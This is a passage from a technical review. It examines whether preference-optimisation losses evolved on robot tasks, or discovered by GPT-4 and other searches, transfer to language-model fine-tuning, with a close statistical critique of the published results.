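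Three schedules are too few to prove that the benchmarks disagree in general, because a complete reversal would occur one time in six even if robot and text scores were unrelated. But this comparison matches the claim most closely, since it concerns variants of the loss that the robot tasks were supposed to inspire, and it gives no evidence that robot scores can help choose between such variants.

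The results for the hand-made losses are more mixed. In the CoLPO test, CPO did slightly better than ORPO, and SLiC-HF did much worse than either. The order is the same on TLA at all three noise levels, but SLiC-HF beats ORPO on the base set, and CPO comes last on mixed-quality data. On Hopper, CPO beats ORPO on all three datasets.

The evidence supports only part of this order. On text, CPO and ORPO differ by 1.5 points with a standard error of about 2.2, so the only clear difference is that SLiC-HF is worse. On TLA, SLiC-HF is more than three standard errors behind ORPO at ε = 0.2 and 0.3, but level with it on mixed-quality data. The noisy robot sets thus predicted one clear failure on text, that of SLiC-HF. They do not provide three independent predictions, since they share the same robot, two agents and losses.

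LPO gives another partial match. It beats CPO, ORPO and SLiC-HF on every TLA dataset except the noisiest (ε = 0.3), where it falls below CPO and ORPO. CoLPO, a related loss with a condition that LPO lacks, beats the same three on text. Whether the TLA results correctly predicted this depends on how noisy the text data are, which nobody measured, and on how much of CoLPO's success came from the extra condition.

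A loss's rank on one robot task is also a poor predictor of its rank on the other. Five hand-made losses have scores on both tasks, after separate tuning for each dataset. In the next table, a rank correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no overall relation.

| Data | Order on TLA, best first | Order on Hopper, best first | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
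| Base | SimPO, IPO, DPO, CPO, ORPO | CPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO, DPO | 0.1 |
| Mixed-quality | SimPO, IPO, DPO, ORPO, CPO | IPO, SimPO, CPO, ORPO, DPO | 0.5 |
| Noisy, ε = 0.1 | IPO, DPO, CPO, ORPO, SimPO | CPO, SimPO, ORPO, IPO, DPO | −0.6 |

With only five losses, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. Some neighbouring scores are also close enough that their order could be chance, especially on the base sets. But several reversals are large. With 10% of labels flipped, DPO beats SimPO by 768 points on TLA and loses to it by 1,101 on Hopper, although SimPO's TLA score is very uncertain. Alfano and colleagues write that the Hopper results confirm their conclusions from TLA. The results may confirm the broad conclusion that existing losses struggle with poor data, but they don't confirm the ranking of the losses.

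A good reason to trust TLA more than Hopper is that TLA starts from a trained agent, as fine-tuning a language model does, while Hopper's policy starts from random weights. But this also means that the ranking depends heavily on the starting policy, and a language model's starting policy differs from both robots'. On TLA, the starting agent has one fixed way of walking that training has to change, whereas a pretrained language model can usually already produce responses like the chosen ones, along with many others.

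### The missing test on flawed text

The robot work studied specific data defects, so the most informative text experiment would add those defects deliberately. The first version did this with mixed-quality data. The latest version has no text experiment that controls the share of flipped labels or mixed-quality pairs.

Alfano and colleagues argued in the intermediate version that dpo-mix-7k, as a real-world dataset, naturally has characteristics of both the noisy and the mixed-quality settings. This is plausible and makes the test more realistic, but the amount of each defect is unknown. On TLA, which loss performs best depends on these amounts, as SimPO's collapse under heavy noise shows. Almost any ranking of the losses on text would match some mixture of the robot datasets, so a match with dpo-mix-7k is weak evidence of transfer.

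The necessary experiment is feasible, since Im and Li trained a model with 8 billion parameters on deliberately flipped labels. If the TLA results carry over to a similar test with 30% of labels flipped, SimPO's performance should drop far more than that of CPO or ORPO, and plain SFT should do at least as well as any of the hand-made losses. If α comes close to 1, TA-MPO should also become less reliable towards the end of training, when its objective is nearly pure SimPO. Comparing checkpoints from different points in training would show whether it does.

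A fairer test of the evolved losses could also rescale their inputs so that typical text margins fall within the range covered in the robot tasks, or fix φ⁻¹ as the logarithm and transfer only g, with a cap on its slope. If such a loss still did poorly, the mismatch in range would not be the main cause of the failure. If it did well on noisy text and CPO did not, that would be direct evidence that a curve found on a walking-robot task is useful for a language model.

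## What happens when the search is run on language models directly?

Searching on a language model avoids the problem of transfer, but each candidate needs a training run that takes far more compute. In *Beyond KL Divergence*, Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs evolved mirror maps for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained the model on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a program can check, not on preference pairs, so their results are about mirror maps, not preference losses. The evolved maps did little better than random ones.

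Lu and colleagues had already searched for preference losses on a language model in 2024, by asking GPT-4 to write them. A few modestly outperformed DPO on a chat benchmark, and two of them resemble the losses evolved on robots in one respect.

### The mirror map in group-based training

Yuan and colleagues built on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an online method. The model generates a group of responses to each prompt, here eight, and a program scores each one, for example 1 if the final number is right and 0 if wrong. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), researchers think such rewards are harder to exploit than reward models learned from preferences.

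Each response then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. If two of the eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. Yuan and colleagues used a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out that step because it gives some prompts too much weight. Averaged over the sampled responses, training maximises

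A(τ) · log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) − α · D_h(π, π_ref),

where A is the advantage and α sets the strength of the penalty. The usual penalty is the KL divergence. Group-Based Mirror Policy Optimization (GBMPO), the method in *Beyond KL Divergence*, allows any Bregman divergence.

GBMPO computes the divergence at each token and sums the results. The function φ⁻¹ therefore receives ordinary next-token probabilities rather than the tiny probabilities of whole responses, which make most potentials unusable in MPO. But the mirror map has a smaller role than in MPO, because φ⁻¹ shapes only the penalty rather than the gradient from every preference pair. It therefore has little effect when α is very small.

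### A search with twelve candidates

The network for φ⁻¹ has 126 hidden units with three parameters each, plus a linear and a logarithmic term, for a total of 380. Yuan and colleagues evolved it separately for mathematics and for programming. Each search ran for 15 iterations with 12 candidates per iteration, or 180 training runs, compared with 65,536 in a search on TLA.

The 12 candidates form six antithetic pairs, so each iteration tests six random directions in a 380-dimensional space. Even with perfectly accurate scores, the cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one would be about 0.12, compared with 0.38 in the robot search. The search can test at most 90 directions over 15 iterations, which leaves at least 290 dimensions unexplored.

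Yuan and colleagues added two safeguards against such noisy estimates. The search updates the map only if the average score of the 12 candidates beats the best average so far. Otherwise, the map stays the same, and the search reuses the top three candidates in the next iteration to save training runs.

Both safeguards have flaws. The average is taken over candidates around the current map, before the step, so the test doesn't show whether the step helps. If a bad step lowers the next average, the published algorithm blocks further steps but doesn't undo the bad one. Reusing the top candidates also inflates the next average if they keep their old scores. When 12 candidates differ only by chance, the best three average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Counting them again raises the next average by about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly equal to its standard error, so the search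 can accept a step without real improvement.

The search runs were also short. Yuan and colleagues say the search requires 180 full training runs, but their settings list 200 steps per search run for mathematics and 100 for programming, while the final models trained for 4,000 and 1,000 steps. At those lengths, a whole search takes as many steps as 9 full runs in mathematics or 18 in programming. The search therefore needs less compute than they suggest, but the short runs bring back the truncation bias that Alfano and colleagues avoided by training every robot to the end. The bias is serious here because the policy starts at the reference policy, where every penalty is zero. After 100 steps the model has moved only a little, so the shape of the penalty has had little effect on it.

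### What evolution added

GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MBPP is a set of short Python tasks. Yuan and colleagues tested the MBPP-trained models, without further training, on HumanEval, a set of 164 other programming problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, with standard deviations over three training runs.

| Penalty | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
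|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 77.7 ± 0.6 | 58.3 ± 0.5 | 53.5 ± 1.0 |
| KL divergence (Dr. GRPO) | 81.2 ± 0.7 | 59.8 ± 0.5 | 62.1 ± 1.4 |
| Squared distance | 86.7 ± 0.4 | 60.2 ± 0.3 | 62.1 ± 1.2 |
| Random neural map | 85.1 ± 0.5 | 60.1 ± 0.6 | 59.5 ± 1.5 |
| Evolved neural map | 85.5 ± 0.4 | 60.8 ± 0.2 | 60.7 ± 0.4 |

On GSM8K, all three alternatives beat the KL baseline by about 4 to 5.5 points, far more than the variation between runs. Plain squared distance, which needs no search, did best. On HumanEval, both neural maps scored below the KL baseline, by 2.6 and 1.4 points. Those gaps are only about four and two problems, so they are weak evidence that neural maps generalise worse.

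Evolution improved on the random maps by 0.4 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MBPP. With three runs each, these differences are about 1.1 and 1.9 standard errors. Yuan and colleagues also tested the penalties with GSPO, a related method that weights whole responses. With GSPO, evolution added 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on MBPP. The random neural map also beat squared distance on GSM8K with GSPO, by 85.3% to 83.6%, so the best penalty depends on the algorithm it is used with.

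Even the 0.7-point gain on MBPP may come from the choice of checkpoint. Yuan and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by validation score, which was step 950 for the evolved map. In their training log, the evolved map scores 58.3% at step 900 and 59.1% at step 1,000, both below the 60.8% it scores at step 950. The random map is ahead at every checkpoint in the log and leads by 0.9 points at the last one.

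To get a steadier signal, the search for programming scored candidates by the share of 90 validation problems that the model solved at least once in ten attempts, not by first-attempt accuracy. On the MBPP test set, the evolved and random maps both reach 63.2% on that measure, and the KL baseline reaches 64.8%.

Yuan and colleagues consider lower variance the main benefit of evolution, because the standard deviation on MBPP fell from 0.6 to 0.2. But a standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise. Even if two methods were equally variable, their measured standard deviations would differ by a factor of three or more about one time in five. The evolved maps do have the lower standard deviation in all four comparisons on GSM8K and MBPP, so the effect may be real, but three of the four differences are only 0.1 points.

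The evolved map also shortened answers on MBPP by 15%, from 57 tokens to 49, a difference of about three standard errors. On GSM8K, however, its answers were slightly longer.

### The shape of the penalty or its strength

Yuan and colleagues multiplied the KL divergence by 0.01 and the neural divergences by 0.0001, so the large gain on GSM8K could come from the difference in penalty strength rather than the choice of divergence.

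The real gap is probably much wider. Every parameter of a neural map in the search starts as a random number with a standard deviation of 0.01. One of these parameters, c, multiplies the logarithm in φ⁻¹, so it contributes c times the KL divergence. If the random maps in the table come from the same distribution, a typical one penalises the KL divergence with a weight of 0.0001 × 0.01, or one millionth, which is 1/10,000 of the baseline's weight. The other terms start similarly small.

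The value of c is also negative in half of the random maps. The MPO search has a rule that keeps the weights nonnegative, but Yuan and colleagues state no such rule. When c is negative, the term rewards the model for moving away from the reference policy. A random map of this kind works almost as well as an evolved one, which suggests that the map hardly matters at this strength and that the gain over the baseline comes from practically removing the penalty. The main text describes the neural maps as adapting during training, which could make them stronger, but the appendix describes them as fixed within each run.

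The coefficient for squared distance is less clear, because the list of settings has a single value for Bregman penalties, 0.0001, which appears in the text only for neural maps. If this value also applies to squared distance, that penalty too is at least 100 times weaker than the baseline's, because half the squared distance between two distributions never exceeds their KL divergence.

The answer lengths on GSM8K don't fit this explanation. The model trained with squared distance averaged 311 tokens per answer and the one trained with the random map averaged 431, but two penalties that are both practically zero should produce similar models. Squared distance may therefore have had a larger coefficient, and its 1.6-point lead over the random map could come from a penalty strong enough to help. Training with the KL divergence at 0.0001, and with no penalty at all, would separate the effect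 of the penalty's shape from that of its strength, but the paper includes neither test.

### Preference losses written by GPT-4

Lu and colleagues searched for the outer function instead of the mirror map. They kept DPO's logarithm and replaced −log σ(z), where z = β(Δ − Δ_ref), with functions that GPT-4 proposed. The outer function later turned out to matter more than the mirror map in the robot searches.

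At the start of the search, GPT-4 received the code and scores of four hand-made losses. It then wrote its reasoning, a name and the code for a new loss. If the code passed some basic tests, the program used it to train a version of gemma-7b that had already been through SFT. The preference pairs came from dpo-mix-7k, the dataset that Alfano and colleagues later used to test CoLPO. The trained model answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 10. The program then sent GPT-4 the average grade and prompted it for the next loss.

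Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 losses this way. Each training run took about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, or roughly 400 GPU-hours in total. A search this small can be enough because GPT-4 combined and adjusted ideas from the literature instead of making random changes, and it could read every earlier formula along with its score.

The scores on MT-Bench were too noisy to rank the losses. The best loss, a blend called DBAQL, scored 7.98 and DPO scored 7.89. But another DPO model, trained by the developers of the recipe that Lu and colleagues followed, scored 7.81, so the gap between the two DPO models was almost as large as the gap between DPO and the best of 100 candidates. On AlpacaEval, which the search had not used, DBAQL won 10.7% of comparisons against GPT-4, slightly fewer than DPO's 11.2%.

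Other losses did better on AlpacaEval. The next table lists DPO and four discovered losses with fixed formulas. The second column compares how hard each loss pushes a pair at z = −1, where training has moved the policy towards the rejected output, with how hard it pushes at z = 1. The last column gives the win rate of the model's summaries against human-preferred ones.

| Loss | Push at z = −1 relative to z = 1 | AlpacaEval (%) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Summaries (%) |
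|---|---|---|---|---|
| PADLL | 1.4 | 14.1 ± 1.0 | 14.9 ± 0.7 | 88.5 ± 1.1 |
| LRML | 2.0 | 13.2 ± 1.0 | 14.8 ± 0.7 | 87.6 ± 1.1 |
| DPO | 2.7 | 11.2 ± 1.0 | 12.8 ± 0.7 | 88.3 ± 1.1 |
| CELL | 5.4 | 10.3 ± 0.9 | 12.3 ± 0.6 | 86.3 ± 1.1 |
| PFL | 15 | 8.2 ± 0.8 | 10.7 ± 0.6 | 79.8 ± 1.4 |

PADLL is DPO's loss with the gradient halved when z is negative. PFL does roughly the opposite, applying a strong hinge loss to wrongly ranked pairs and half of DPO's loss to the rest. LRML and CELL both combine DPO's loss with the exponential e^(−z), which is very steep for negative z. CELL uses the exponential for all z, while LRML uses it mainly for positive z.

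The less a loss concentrates on wrongly ranked pairs, the better it does on AlpacaEval, and the order of the losses on summaries is nearly the same. This agrees with the robot results, where the evolved losses put more weight on pairs that the policy already ranked correctly. The agreement is more interesting because the searches with GPT-4 and the evolution strategy were independent and used different tasks.

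The pattern is still based on only five losses and was noticed after the fact. It doesn't extend to SLiC, which won 10.7% with a push that is constant up to z = 1 and then stops. The improvement over DPO is also small. PADLL's lead on the raw win rate is two standard errors, and after length control the other DPO model scores 14.7%, level with PADLL and LRML.

### A loss that starts by pushing the wrong way

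Lu and colleagues chose LRML as their main result and renamed it DiscoPOP (Discovered Preference Optimization). Its formula is

f(z) = (1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−z)) + s · e^(−z), with s = σ(z/0.05).

The exponential term is larger than the logistic term, and s switches from one to the other within a narrow range around zero, so the loss rises between z = −0.12 and z = 0.07, although a preference loss should fall as z grows. At β = 0.05, the value used throughout the search, the loss rises when Δ − Δ_ref is between about −2.4 and 1.4. Every pair starts at zero, inside this range, so DiscoPOP at first pushes the policy towards the rejected output. The MPO search could not have found this loss, because its networks for g never decrease.

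Updates from other pairs can move a pair out of the dip, but some pairs may stay there. Lu and colleagues plot training statistics for four losses, and DiscoPOP was the worst of them at ranking held-out pairs, although its responses scored well. They suggest that the dip might help by adding randomness or by acting as a curriculum, but they didn't test either idea.

The dip also makes the loss sensitive to β. Its width in Δ is inversely proportional to β, so at β = 0.01 it stretches from about −12 to 7. In an experiment that used DiscoPOP at this β to train GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, the model got stuck writing mostly negative ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that training had settled at the bottom of the dip. At β = 2.5 and above, the loss spiked and the model collapsed. The search used only β = 0.05, the value given to GPT-4 in its prompt.

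Alfano and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary because one could combine DiscoPOP's outer function with a learned mirror map. However, their one-step and two-step searches with a fixed g returned the logarithm, which DiscoPOP already uses.

### Searches since DiscoPOP

Later searches on language models have mostly moved to checkable rewards, as *Beyond KL Divergence* did. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, had Gemini 3 Pro propose changes to GRPO, write the code and analyse the results. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 64 algorithms, including GRPO, and the best raised a weighted score over six mathematics benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5.

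About 3.3 of those 4.6 points come from one benchmark, AIME 2025, where the model solved 13 of 30 problems instead of 8 within 32 attempts. The search selected algorithms by this same weighted score, so the winner's result is probably inflated. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limited the number of controlled follow-up trials. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which describes a search for reinforcement-learning algorithms outside language modelling, deals with the same uncertainty by training and scoring candidates repeatedly.

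*AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to DiscoPOP, doesn't train language models with the losses it finds. It uses a language model to write preference losses for policies that solve routing and scheduling problems. Such a policy proposes several solutions, and the program can rank them exactly by objective value, so the labels contain no noise. The search first finds a loss for single pairs of solutions, then keeps that loss fixed while it finds a rule for weighting the pairs against each other.

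Two features of this search address problems in the earlier ones. Before training, each candidate must pass several checks, including whether swapping the two solutions reverses the direction of the gradient. DiscoPOP would fail this check for some margins near the edge of its dip. The program also trains each candidate briefly from both a new policy and a partly trained one, so a loss that helps only early in training has less of an advantage. Gu and colleagues report that the discovered losses beat the best hand-designed ones on all four types of problem, including at problem sizes the search had not used.

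*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes a related method for training language models on noisy preference pairs. It keeps DPO's formula and learns a weight for each pair. The inner loop trains the policy on the weighted pairs, and the outer loop adjusts a small network that sets the weights, using approximate gradients instead of evolution. The outer loop needs no clean labels or true reward, because it scores the policy by how consistent it stays when the prompts are altered. The method outperformed several robust versions of DPO at medium and high noise levels. Consistency is only a stand-in for quality, since a model can be consistently wrong, but measuring it is one way to run an outer loop on real preference data.
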